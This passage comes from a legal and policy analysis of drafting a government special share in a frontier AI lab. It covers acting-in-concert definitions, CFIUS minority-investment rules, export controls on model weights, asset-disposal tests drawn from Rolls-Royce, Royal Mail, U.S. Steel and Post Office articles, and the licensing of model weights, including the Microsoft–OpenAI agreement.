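> Persons act in concert if they have any agreement or understanding, binding or not, about how to vote, hold or sell shares in the Company, whether or not they seek control of it. Persons that the same state owns or controls always act in concert. Persons that share a manager, or an investor holding 20 per cent or more of each, act in concert unless they satisfy the Special Shareholder that they decide independently. Persons do not act in concert merely because they take part in the same funding round or sign a voting agreement offered to all investors in it.

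The exception for voting agreements could let a foreign lead investor write terms that gave it real power over the others' votes. The exception should therefore cover only standard terms that the government has seen in advance. The definition also does little about four unconnected funds that reach a private understanding by telephone. They would be acting in concert under its first sentence, but no presumption would apply, so proving it would require evidence of the call.

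A presumption also gives the government leverage over the lab's funding. The sample lab makes a loss every year, and investors may withdraw if they have to wait months to learn whether they count as a group. The articles could reduce this risk by treating the investors as independent if the government does not reply within 20 business days. Rolls-Royce's articles allow the same period for objections to a changed definition.

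## Can a minority stake give access without control?

Suppose a foreign fund buys 4% of the votes in the sample lab. The deal lets the fund send an observer to board meetings and gives it monthly briefings from the research team. The fund acts alone, so limb (1) counts only its own 4%, and the lab does not need the government's consent. The fund cannot decide anything at the lab, but after a year of briefings it may have picked up know-how that a rival would pay for.

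### Why Congress went beyond control

Until 2018, American investment review had the same gap. CFIUS could review only foreign investments that could give the investor control, meaning power over the company's important matters. Laura Black, who directed investment security policy at the US Treasury when it wrote the current rules, testified that some foreign investors were buying stakes too small to give control but still getting unpublished technical information and a say in how the company stored and protected it (openparliament.ca).

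Much of the concern was about China. In January 2018 Senate testimony, Mulvenon (2018) warned that Beijing could turn American advantages in fields such as AI into its own by investing in the technology, buying it or co-opting it. That August, Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was partly meant to let CFIUS deal with minority investors that lack control but are not passive. The Treasury's detailed rules took effect in February 2020.

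### The covered-investment test

The rules in Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, call such a stake a "covered investment". The investor must be foreign and must acquire equity, or something that can convert into equity, without gaining control. Whether the investment is covered then depends on what the company does and what rights the investor gets.

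The company must do at least one of the following:

- produce, design, test or develop "critical technologies";
- operate, supply or perform certain other functions for listed critical infrastructure, such as major oil pipelines and internet exchange points;
- hold or collect sensitive personal data on US citizens.

An AI lab could meet the third condition by holding sensitive data, even if its models are not critical technologies. Sensitive data includes identifiable information about people's health, or about their finances if it could reveal hardship. Such data normally counts only if the company has held it on more than a million people within the past year. A lab with a popular chatbot probably meets that minimum, because users ask about their illnesses and debts. The minimum does not apply if the lab tailors products for American military or intelligence agencies.

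The investor must also get at least one of three rights. One is access to "material nonpublic technical information", which means unpublished know-how about listed infrastructure or unpublished information needed to design, develop or produce a critical technology. Financial results do not count, and neither does a notice that the company has finished a prototype, if it contains no technical details. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) explains that a right of access is enough, whether or not the investor uses it.

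A foreign investor's minority stake can also fall under CFIUS review if it comes with a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director. CFIUS does not have to show that the investor learned anything at board meetings.

The last is involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technologies, sensitive data or listed infrastructure. Merely advising the person who decides can count as involvement. Substantive decisions include those about research budgets, security protocols and strategic partnerships, but not purely administrative matters.

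There is no minimum stake for a covered investment. Commenters asked for one, but the Treasury Department refused because CFIUS considers the size of an investment along with the other facts. In an example from eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* that is close to the sample fund's case, a foreign company buys 4% of a business that makes a critical technology and gains the right to observe its board meetings. This is a covered investment, so CFIUS may review it, but it may still approve it.

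### Passive funds, excepted states and known investors

Foreign investors often put money into American start-ups through venture funds. They usually do so as limited partners, who supply money and leave the decisions to a general partner. Under eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can sit on a fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment, provided that:

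- the general partner is not foreign and has exclusive management of the fund;
- neither the committee nor the limited partner can control the fund's investments, or the general partner's decisions about the companies it invests in;
- the limited partner cannot dismiss the general partner on its own;
- the limited partner gets none of the three rights.

If a limited partner gets technical information from the company, the partner's indirect stake becomes a covered investment, even if the rest of the fund is passive. A special share could use the same approach for pooled vehicles that are hard to deal with under an ownership cap. The government would only have to work out what each investor can see, rather than how much of the money came from one state.

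The rules also exempt investors from a few allied countries. CFIUS began with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom because of their close intelligence and defence-industry ties with the United States, and later added New Zealand. For a company from one of these "excepted" states to qualify, at least 75% of its directors must be nationals of the United States or an excepted state, and any foreign investor with 10% or more must come from an excepted state. If the company is privately held, investors from the United States and excepted states must own at least 80% of it. The same conditions apply to each of its parent companies.

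A British fund with an all-British board and one Saudi investor holding 15% would fail these conditions. Under BAE's articles, the same fund would count as British, because foreigners hold less than 30% of its votes. The exemption covers only non-controlling stakes, so CFIUS can still review a British takeover of an American lab.

Before the Treasury finalised these rules in January 2020, some commenters also asked for an exemption for "trusted investors", based on an investor's record rather than its nationality. The Treasury refused, partly because it thought such criteria were a poor basis for deciding which deals CFIUS could review. The Trump administration now plans to use similar criteria to decide which investors get a faster review. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier entry for allied investors that avoid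 partnering with American adversaries, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

The resulting Known Investor Program lets CFIUS vet an investor before the investor has a deal to file. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026) describes a pilot that the Treasury began with several frequent filers in May 2025. The Treasury published proposed criteria in February 2026. They do not formally limit the programme to particular countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Investors would need a history of filing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and few ties to adversary countries. In September, a Treasury official said the programme was still a pilot and should go live early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects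 to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026).

As special shareholder, the government could vet regular investors in advance in the same way, which would reduce delays for a lab that raises money several times a year. But vetting only establishes who an investor is, so the government would still need to know what the lab plans to show that investor.

Investors may also be getting harder to identify. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026) reports that some members of Congress worried about anonymous shell companies, particularly since the administration narrowed the rules on reporting who owns a company. In *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the think tank ITIF proposes that Congress require Chinese-origin companies in strategic industries to report minority stakes and rights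 to transfer intellectual property, among other things. This would expose some deals that an ownership cap misses.

### When the parties must file

Filing with CFIUS is mostly voluntary, but in two main cases the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

The first case is a state-backed investor buying at least 25% of the votes in one of the three kinds of company, when a single foreign state, other than an excepted one, holds at least 49% of the investor. GIC, for example, which belongs entirely to the Singaporean state, would have to file before buying 25% of a lab, but this rule would not apply if it bought 4%.

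The second case has no minimum stake. The parties must file if the company has a critical technology and would need a US licence to export it to the investor or to certain large shareholders of the investor. Exceptions include some American-managed funds. The sample fund's duty to file therefore depends largely on whether a frontier model is a critical technology.

### Are model weights a critical technology?

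CFIUS relies mainly on export controls to define critical technologies, rather than keeping its own list. The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* covers weapons, nuclear items, certain pathogens and toxins, emerging technologies that the government has specifically controlled, and goods and software on the Commerce Department's list that are controlled for reasons such as national security or regional stability. The Treasury cannot add AI models by itself, because Congress wrote the definition into FIRRMA.

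In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the Commerce list for the first time, under entry 4E091, which covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the entry exempted models whose weights were already widely available, and closed models less powerful than the best of those available models. The weights of the strongest closed models therefore seem to have become critical technologies. The entry did not list training methods, but an investor's access to them could still count, because they were information necessary to develop the listed weights.

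The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But a year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Since the CFIUS definition depends on what is on the list, not on whether anyone enforces the rule, model weights probably still counted.

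That changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the 4E091 entry is gone. A frontier model's weights and training methods are therefore no longer critical technologies in their own right. A model built for a weapon might still be on the munitions list. A lab that designs its own advanced AI chips probably still develops a critical technology, but the information that counts would then be about the chips.

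This greatly weakens the test for the sample fund. Its briefings on training no longer count as access to technical information, because that definition requires a critical technology or listed infrastructure. A say in which models the lab releases would not count as involvement either. The observer's seat still makes the stake a covered investment if the lab holds enough sensitive data about its users, but the fund probably does not have to file. A lab that sells only to businesses and holds little personal data could fall outside the test, although CFIUS could still review any deal that gave a foreigner control of it.

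If a special share had borrowed the CFIUS definition, it would have stopped protecting weights on the same day, as a side effect of a rule mainly about chips. The drafter should therefore describe the protected technology in the lab's own articles, where limb (3) prevents changes without the government's consent.

### Adding an access trigger to the sample clause

An extra limb, based on the three CFIUS rights, might read:

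> (1A) neither the Company nor any company it controls may give a foreign investor:
>
> (a) model weights, source code or unpublished information that would materially help anyone to train a comparable model;
>
> (b) a seat on the board, a right to attend its meetings or a right to nominate a director; or
>
> (c) any role, other than by voting shares, in decisions about how the Company trains, secures, licenses or releases its models.
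>
> An "investor" is anyone who holds shares, has a right to acquire them or is negotiating to acquire them. This limb applies regardless of when, or under what agreement, the Company gives the access.

Limb (1A) requires consent for the observer's seat and the briefings. The table compares limb (1A) with the CFIUS test for several rights that a 4% foreign investor might receive. In this comparison, the investor is not from an excepted state, and the lab is American, has a popular chatbot and trains models that the 2025 entry covered.

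| What the investor gets | Covered investment while weights were listed? | Covered investment now? | Consent needed under limb (1A)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's seat on the board | Yes | Yes, because of the users' data | Yes |
| Monthly briefings on training methods | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A say in which models to release | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A say in how the lab uses its users' health data | Yes | Yes | No, unless it affects how the lab trains or secures its models |
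| Notice that a training run has finished, with no details | No | No | No |

Limb (1A) uses "materially help" because the CFIUS word, "necessary", is too narrow for know-how. A record of failed training runs could save a rival months of work, but the rival could have trained its model without it, so an investor could argue that the record was not necessary. "Materially help" is vaguer, but the articles could make it easier to apply by listing information that never needs consent, such as financial results, published research and access to products on ordinary customer terms.

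The definition of an investor includes anyone still negotiating to invest, because serious buyers usually inspect a company's technology before they pay. Otherwise, a foreign fund could study the lab's training methods, decide not to invest and leave with what it had learned. But requiring consent for every inspection would slow fundraising. The government could approve a standard set of documents for prospective investors, so that the lab would need specific consent only to show them more.

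### Domestic investors and later agreements

CFIUS can review only foreign investors. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, but both companies are American, so the covered-investment test did not apply. A domestic investor can be a rival of the lab, and unless the government also holds a special share in that investor, it has no veto over what the investor does with knowledge gained from the lab.

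There is a good case for applying paragraph (a) to every investor, since domestic investors could copy weights and training methods as easily as foreign ones. Extending paragraphs (b) and (c) to domestic investors is harder to justify, because the government could then veto ordinary board appointments and might use that power to influence the lab's other decisions.

An investor can also buy its shares first and get access later. Part 800 partly deals with this by letting CFIUS review a change in an existing investor's rights. In one of Part 800's examples, a foreign company buys 10% of an American company with no special rights, and the American company later enlarges its board and lets the investor appoint a director. CFIUS can review that change even though the investor has bought no more shares.

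A side agreement is less clear-cut. Suppose the sample fund buys 4% with no special rights and, six months later, signs a research agreement that gives it the training methods. Even if those methods still counted as technical information, the fund could argue that its access came from an ordinary commercial contract rather than its investment. CFIUS could reply that the fund's rights had changed, or use its separate power over evasion if the two deals were part of one plan. But CFIUS might never learn of the second agreement if the parties had no duty to file.

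Limb (1A) applies whenever the lab gives an investor the information, so there is no need to argue about which agreement gave the access. It does not apply to a business partner that gets the same information but never seeks a share. The CFIUS test has the same limit, since an "investment" requires acquiring equity or a right to it.

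## What counts as disposing of a material asset?

A buyer that wants a lab's model can offer to buy it directly, without buying any of the lab's shares. The government must then rely on limb (2) of the sample clause, which covers disposals. Existing special shares use two designs. Rolls-Royce's sets a size threshold above which the company needs consent for a sale. U.S. Steel's lists particular acts, such as closing a factory, mostly regardless of the sums involved.

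### The Rolls-Royce threshold

Under Article 18 of Rolls-Royce's articles, the board needs the minister's consent to dispose of the whole or a "material" part of the group's assets. A part is material if it meets any one of these tests:

- its net assets, in the latest audited accounts, are at least 25% of the group's;
- the buyer pays at least 25% of the group's net assets for it;
- its average profits over the last three financial periods, before tax and interest, are at least 25% of the group's.

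The same tests apply separately to the nuclear business, so a sale that is small relative to the whole group can still need consent if it includes a quarter of that business.

The sample clause leaves out the price test, the test most likely to cover a sale of model weights. If a rival paid $20 billion for the sample lab's best model, the price would be a third of the lab's $60 billion in net assets, and the lab would need consent under the Rolls-Royce wording. The lab could not avoid this by selling the weights and the training code separately for $10 billion each, because Article 18 adds connected disposals together.

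But the price test is weakest where the government has most reason to worry. A foreign buyer might pay only $5 billion for the same model, or 8% of the lab's net assets, because the lab's owners expect a favour in return. Article 18 counts the total value the seller receives, not just cash, so in principle it includes the favour. But someone would have to prove that the favour was part of the deal and estimate its value.

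Transfers within the group are exempt. The group includes any company that Rolls-Royce controls through its shareholding, so a lab bound by the same wording could move its weights to a subsidiary in which an outsider already owned 49%. The subsidiary could also issue new shares to an outsider. Article 18 treats this dilution as a disposal, but the disposal is material only if the group loses control of the subsidiary.

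Even then, the asset test usually counts only the part of the subsidiary that the group gives up. Suppose the sample lab puts $24 billion of computers, 40% of its net assets, into a subsidiary, and an outsider takes 55% of the shares. Ignoring the money the outsider pays in, the lab gives up $13.2 billion, or 22% of its net assets, which is below the threshold. If the subsidiary were in the nuclear business, Article 18 would count all of it. The drafter of a lab's special share should copy the nuclear rule, because an outsider who controls a subsidiary can copy the whole of any model it holds.

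### Why the accounts leave out the weights

A company that buys a chip records it as an asset at the price it paid. The rules are much stricter for things a company develops itself. Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, research is an expense in the year the company does it. Development costs become an asset only once the company can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. A lab may not know whether a training run has produced a useful model until the run is over. By then it has spent most of the money, and under IAS 38 it cannot later record those expenses as an asset. American rules also treat most research and development as an expense, but they require companies to record some software costs as assets, so practice may differ between labs.

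Recording the cost would not help much anyway. If the sample lab recorded the full $2 billion cost of a training run, the model would still be only about 3% of its net assets. A rival that bought the model for $20 billion would normally record it at that price, even if it was worth almost nothing in the seller's accounts.

Rolls-Royce's articles offer a possible solution. If the minister asks, the company's auditors must determine the relevant values, and they can make any adjustments they consider appropriate. This might let them value an AI model realistically, but they would have to start from the published accounts, and the minister would have to learn of the sale in time to ask.

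### Profits, losses and turnover

A profits test gives absurd results for a company that makes losses. Under Rolls-Royce's wording, an asset is material if its profits are "not less than" a quarter of the group's. If the sample lab has lost an average of $8 billion a year, the threshold is a loss of $2 billion. Read literally, the test would then count office furniture as material, because earning nothing is better than losing $2 billion. It would also count a chatbot business that earns $3 billion a year, but not a research division that loses $3 billion.

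The articles of Royal Mail Holdings (2009), which then owned the British postal service and belonged to the government, use a ratio instead. They divide the asset's profits by the group's and require consent if the result is 25% or more. Dividing the chatbot business's profit by the group's loss gives minus 37.5%, so the lab does not need consent to dispose of it. Dividing the research division's loss by the group's loss gives plus 37.5%, so the lab does need consent. The two sets of articles therefore disagree about both businesses. A court would probably reject these literal readings, but it is hard to see what would replace them.

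Royal Mail's articles also include a turnover test, which works better. If the sample lab has revenue of $20 billion and its best model brings in $12 billion, the model accounts for 60% of turnover, and selling it needs consent whatever its book value. But the test misses a model the lab has trained but not yet released, because that model has no turnover, and it may be the lab's most capable.

Royal Mail's asset test is less useful for a lab than Rolls-Royce's. It values most of the assets sold at book value, whatever the price, and compares them with the group's gross assets, before subtracting debts. If the sample lab had borrowed $40 billion, its gross assets would be $100 billion, and $15 billion of computers would be 15% of them. But Royal Mail's articles also add together all transactions from the previous 12 months that the government has not already approved, whether or not they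 are connected. A lab could not avoid that rule by selling to several unrelated buyers in the same year.

### The U.S. Steel list

The second design does without a general threshold. U.S. Steel's charter of June 2025, its Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, lists acts that need the written consent of Donald Trump while he is President, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the list in full. Among other things, the company needs consent to:

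- change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- reduce or delay the investments it has promised;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 2030;
- make a material acquisition of an American competitor;
- let its average prices fall below 85% of a steel price index;
- "close, idle or sell" its Granite City Works before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035.

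The last item has no minimum size, so it protects the smallest production site as much as the largest. It has exceptions for "Temporary Idling" and for force majeure (events outside the company's control).

According to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, the company's public summary of the government's rights includes a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, which is not in the list that Techdirt quotes. That right may be in the national security agreement, which is not public. If a lab's articles left out an act that both sides thought they covered, the government would have to rely on some other document to stop it.

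U.S. Steel has since restated its charter. Trump (2025), *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, dated November 20, cites a Sixth certificate that sets out his powers in Article IV(B) rather than Article VI. He names one Commerce Department official to exercise them and appoints another as a company director. The letter does not list the acts subject to veto, so the June wording of that list may have changed.

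### What happened at Granite City

U.S. Steel had stopped making raw steel at Granite City, in southern Illinois, before the golden share existed. It idled one blast furnace there in 2019 and the last one in 2023, according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). The plant still turned steel slabs into rolls of sheet steel for carmakers and other industries.

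In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, the company told the roughly 800 workers that this would stop in November. It planned to concentrate on processing at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay off any of the Granite City workers or cut their pay.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the idea of paying people at a stopped plant "nonsense". According to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), he telephoned U.S. Steel chief executive Dave Burritt and told him that he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to the plant "indefinitely". It said it had found a solution but did not describe it.

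Three days later the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* treats this as an exercise of the veto, but the White House described only a threat. The steelworkers' union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company replied that it was complying in full. Because the company backed down, nobody had to decide whether the plan needed consent.

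### Was the plant going to be idle?

U.S. Steel could have argued that it was not closing, idling or selling anything, because it would still have owned the plant and employed the workforce, and could presumably have restarted production later. The furnaces were already cold when it accepted the charter, so "idle" could hardly mean that the plant had stopped making raw steel.

The plan probably counted as idling. In the steel industry, a company that idles a plant normally stops production but keeps the plant so that it can restart. A sheet mill that receives no slabs produces nothing, even if its workers are all still paid.

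The remaining exception is for temporary idling. Lutnick had described it on social media as covering "normal-course temporary idling for safety, upgrades, etc.", according to the law firm Cravath. U.S. Steel's reason, to use its other plants more efficiently, does not fit that description well. But the charter defines "Temporary Idling", and a court would follow that definition rather than Lutnick's summary.

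The plan might also have needed consent under another item on the list, which covers material changes to the company's steel sourcing strategy. But that item exempts changes intended to benefit the company, and most companies could say that about almost any change.

Rolls-Royce's threshold would not have applied to Granite City, because U.S. Steel was not going to part with the plant. A list can cover acts that do not show up in the accounts, as long as the drafter chooses the right verb. Lists also suit steelworks because a steelworks keeps the same location and name for decades, whereas a list of AI models could be out of date within months.

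### How the Post Office protects its name

British drafters have already used a list to protect assets that barely appear in the accounts. Royal Mail's articles required the government's consent before the group sold or mortgaged the trade marks "Royal Mail", "The Post Office" and "Parcelforce Worldwide", or granted an exclusive licence that stopped the group from using them. In developed countries, the group also needed consent to let the marks lapse. The articles of the Post Office (2020), which the government also owns, protect its own trade mark in much the same way. IAS 38 bars companies from recording brands they have built themselves, so the marks may well have had no book value, but they were still protected because the consent requirement had no minimum value.

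The Post Office also defines a transaction widely, covering "parting with or sharing of ownership" of any asset, including by joint venture. If the sample lab put its weights into a company that it owned equally with a foreign partner, it could claim that it had not sold them, but it would be sharing their ownership. A transaction is subject to a veto only if it also meets a further test, such as how important the asset is.

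One of those tests is whether the business needs the asset. The Post Office needs consent to give up an asset if it could not reasonably be expected to carry on its planned business without it. Royal Mail's version refers instead to providing postal services to the standard the law requires. Both make an exception if the group keeps exclusive use of the asset for the rest of its useful life, so the group could sell a sorting office and lease it back for that period.

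A test of function suits a lab better than a test of book value, because a lab's best model is plainly essential to its business. But the postal version of the function test applies only when the group "ceases to own or retain" its interest in the asset, and a lab that sells only a copy of its weights still keeps its interest in the original.

Both sets of articles exclude transactions in the ordinary course of business. A lab's articles need a similar exclusion, or it would need consent every time it sold a subscription. Royal Mail's articles also exclude anything "of a revenue nature", meaning a deal that produces ongoing income rather than one that buys or sells a lasting asset. A lab that let a partner use its model for an annual fee could argue that the fee was revenue. The Post Office's later articles omit those words, and a lab's should too. Even "ordinary course" is risky, since a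 lab that had sold copies of its models to nine customers could describe the tenth sale as ordinary business.

### Delaware's test of quality

Many American companies, including U.S. Steel, are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders must approve a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. In *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether this rule covered the sale, for about $1.2 billion, of the publisher of London's *Daily Telegraph*. The seller's controlling shareholder, a company linked to the press owner Conrad Black, wanted a vote so it could block the sale.

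The court considered both quantity and quality: whether the assets were large enough to be vital to the company, and whether selling them was out of the ordinary and would fundamentally affect the company's existence and purpose. The Telegraph business brought in about half of the company's revenue, but the company would still have a profitable group of newspapers in Chicago, so the court decided that shareholders did not need to vote. It gave no weight to the *Telegraph*'s prestige, because quality in this test meant economic importance to the shareholders.

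By that standard, the sample lab could probably sell its best model without a shareholder vote if it kept its staff, its computers and a slightly older model that customers would pay for. It could certainly sell a copy of its best model. The Delaware rule protects shareholders, who care about what their company has left after a sale, but a government with a special share has to care about what the buyer has gained. The government should therefore not use the phrase "substantially all", though it can adopt the idea that an asset may matter because of what it does as well as its size.

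### A definition by name and function

For a lab, it seems best to name the most important models and then use function to cover the ones that nobody has named yet. An extra limb might read:

> (2A) neither the Company nor any company it controls may sell, give away, pledge or share ownership of a protected asset, or of a copy of one, whatever its price or book value.
>
> A "protected asset" is:
>
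> (a) the weights of any model named in the Schedule;
>
> (b) the weights of any other model that can do substantially the same work as a model named in the Schedule, or more; and
>
> (c) the code, data and records that the Company would need to train such a model again.
>
> Transfers between the Company and its wholly owned subsidiaries do not need consent. The Company needs consent before a subsidiary that holds a protected asset stops being wholly owned.

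The words about copies cover a sale in which the lab keeps its own weights. The last paragraph stops the lab from moving a model to a subsidiary and then bringing in an outsider. "Pledge" covers a loan secured on the weights, because the lender could take them if the lab did not repay. A licence, which lets someone use a model without owning it, may fall outside this wording.

The table compares limb (2A) with the British numerical tests. It uses the figures above for the sample lab and leaves out the profits tests, which do not work for a loss-making company.

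| What the lab does | Consent under Rolls-Royce's tests? | Consent under Royal Mail's tests? | Consent under limb (2A)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells $15 billion of spare computers at book value | Yes, 25% of net assets | No, 15% of gross assets | No |
| Sells its best model for $20 billion and keeps no copy | Yes, because of the price | Yes, because of turnover | Yes |
| Makes the same sale for $5 billion | No | Yes, because of turnover | Yes |
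| Sells a copy of its best model for $5 billion | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sells an unreleased, more capable model for $5 billion | No | No | Yes |

Limb (2) could stay in the sample clause to cover bulk sales of equipment, with turnover replacing profits.

The lab would add each new model to the Schedule when training finished, and the government would need a quick way to remove old ones. If a two-year-old model stayed in the Schedule, paragraph (b) would protect every model that could match it, perhaps including many that anyone can download. The lab would then need consent for transfers that could do no harm.

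Paragraph (b) is also the vaguest part of the definition. Two models may be equally good at writing code but differ greatly in chemistry, and a lab that wanted to sell one of them would stress the differences. The articles could name an independent evaluator to settle such disputes, but that would take time.

The wording would have a larger effect on labs that publish their weights. Publishing a model probably amounts to giving away copies, so the government could veto the open release of any model as capable as those in the Schedule. Some governments might want that power, but a lab whose business depended on open models would be unwise to accept it without an exception.

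The postal companies' articles contain two provisions that could limit delays. Transactions that the government has approved in the company's strategic plan do not need separate consent, so a lab could get routine loans and asset sales approved once a year. Royal Mail's articles also gave the government ten business days to answer most requests, or twenty if it asked for more time, after which the company could treat silence as consent. Missing that deadline would be much more serious for a sale of model weights than for the sale of a sorting office, because the government could not expect to get every copy back.

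## Can a licence hand over a model without selling it?

Limb (2A) requires consent when a lab sells a copy of its best model. The lab could instead keep ownership and license the model, which means letting another company use it on agreed terms. The other company may receive the same file either way. Only its legal rights differ, and a contract can give a licensee almost all of an owner's rights.

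### What a licence of weights can include

The narrowest licence lets a company run the model. If the company does this itself, it needs the weights, suitable chips and the inference code, which is the software that uses the weights to produce answers. A right to modify the model lets the company train it further on its own data, which can add a skill or remove a safeguard. That produces new weights, and the contract should settle who owns them.

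A right to train successors is worth more because it lets the licensee start its next model from the licensed weights, or use the licensed model to write and grade training material. If the licensee also gets the lab's training methods, it can build a successor from scratch and may not need the lab again.

A right to sublicense lets the licensee pass its rights on, perhaps to a foreign affiliate that the lab has never dealt with. An exclusive licence stops the lab from licensing the model to anyone else and, in its strictest form, from using the model. When the licence ends, the contract may require the licensee to delete its copies, or may let it keep them and any models it has trained from them.

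If a lab grants a strictly exclusive, irrevocable licence to modify a model, train successors and sublicense, for as long as the model is useful, the lab keeps title but little else. It can't run the model, stop the licensee from changing it, or get it back.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is less extreme but is the best-known licence of frontier models. The companies rewrote it when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The table lists the terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced.

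| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licensed through 2032, including models built after AGI | Licensed through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Research methods | Licensed through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| Using OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Allowed, within limits on computing power | Not mentioned |
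| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms separate "research IP", the confidential methods for developing models, from the rest of OpenAI's technology. Model weights, architecture, inference code and the code for further training are not research IP, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them for longer than its rights to the methods.

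Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's released models run through 2032, but its rights to models that OpenAI intends only for research or its own internal use could end in 2030 or earlier, because those models count as research IP. A model's category therefore depends on OpenAI's intentions, which can change. A special share that protected only "released" models would have a similar weakness, because a lab could license its most capable model before releasing it.

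The limits on computing power only slightly restricted Microsoft's right to train successors. They applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. According to OpenAI, the limits were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft could therefore use the licensed technology to try to match the best models of the day.

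Exclusivity also gave Microsoft some control over whom OpenAI could supply. OpenAI announced in October that it could "now" offer its programming interface to US national security customers on any cloud, and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This implies that the earlier contract had restricted both. An exclusive licence can limit what a lab may supply to its own government.

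### Why the companies stopped relying on AGI

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), this was seen as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The October agreement required an independent panel to verify any declaration. Six months later, the companies removed AGI from the payment terms and ended the exclusivity that had depended on it. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI still pays 20% of its revenue under the arrangement, but the payments no longer depend on whether it has reached AGI.

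These two companies were well advised and had billions of dollars at stake, yet they still found the milestone difficult to work with. A government should be wary of using AGI as a trigger in a special share, because it is much harder to tell whether a lab has built AGI than whether it has sent someone a file.

The April amendment made the licence legally less like a sale, because OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. But Microsoft kept its access to the models and stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI. In an earnings call two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the result as a royalty-free frontier model with all the IP rights until 2032, and said "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026).

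Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that by June, Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI with frontier models of its own. Microsoft did not necessarily build them from OpenAI's technology. But a government that cared about who could build frontier models would have learned little from the change to a "non-exclusive" licence.

### What cloud companies got from their partners

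The US competition and consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that several of these deals gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, including models, training methods and source code. Some deals also included rights to test or commercialise that technology.

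The staff anonymised most of the evidence, so readers cannot tell which company got what. The documents also run only to September 2024. But they do show what the cloud companies wanted. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

At least one deal let the companies place employees in each other's teams. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about intellectual property and technology. A special share that covered only the files listed in a licence would miss much of what the licensee learned this way, even if nobody changed employer.

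The ownership cap would not have helped much either. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, but according to public reports their shares carried no votes.

The report also quotes Nadella from November 2023, during the upheaval over Altman's dismissal. If OpenAI disappeared the next day, he said, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing power and data. He may have been trying to reassure Microsoft's customers. But if he was right, Microsoft could have carried on without OpenAI, even though it had bought neither the company nor its models.

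### When is a licence really a sale?

American courts have long had to distinguish licensing a patent from selling it. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Waterman v. Mackenzie* (1891), concerned a patent for fountain pens. Lewis Waterman transferred the patent to his wife the day after he received it. She then gave him the "sole and exclusive" right to make and sell the pens, in return for 25 cents per pen, and mortgaged the patent for $6,500.

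Waterman sued a competitor but did not own enough of the patent to bring the case. His agreement omitted the right to use pens that other people had made, so it was a "mere license" even though it sounded exclusive. A mortgage had transferred ownership of the patent to the lender.

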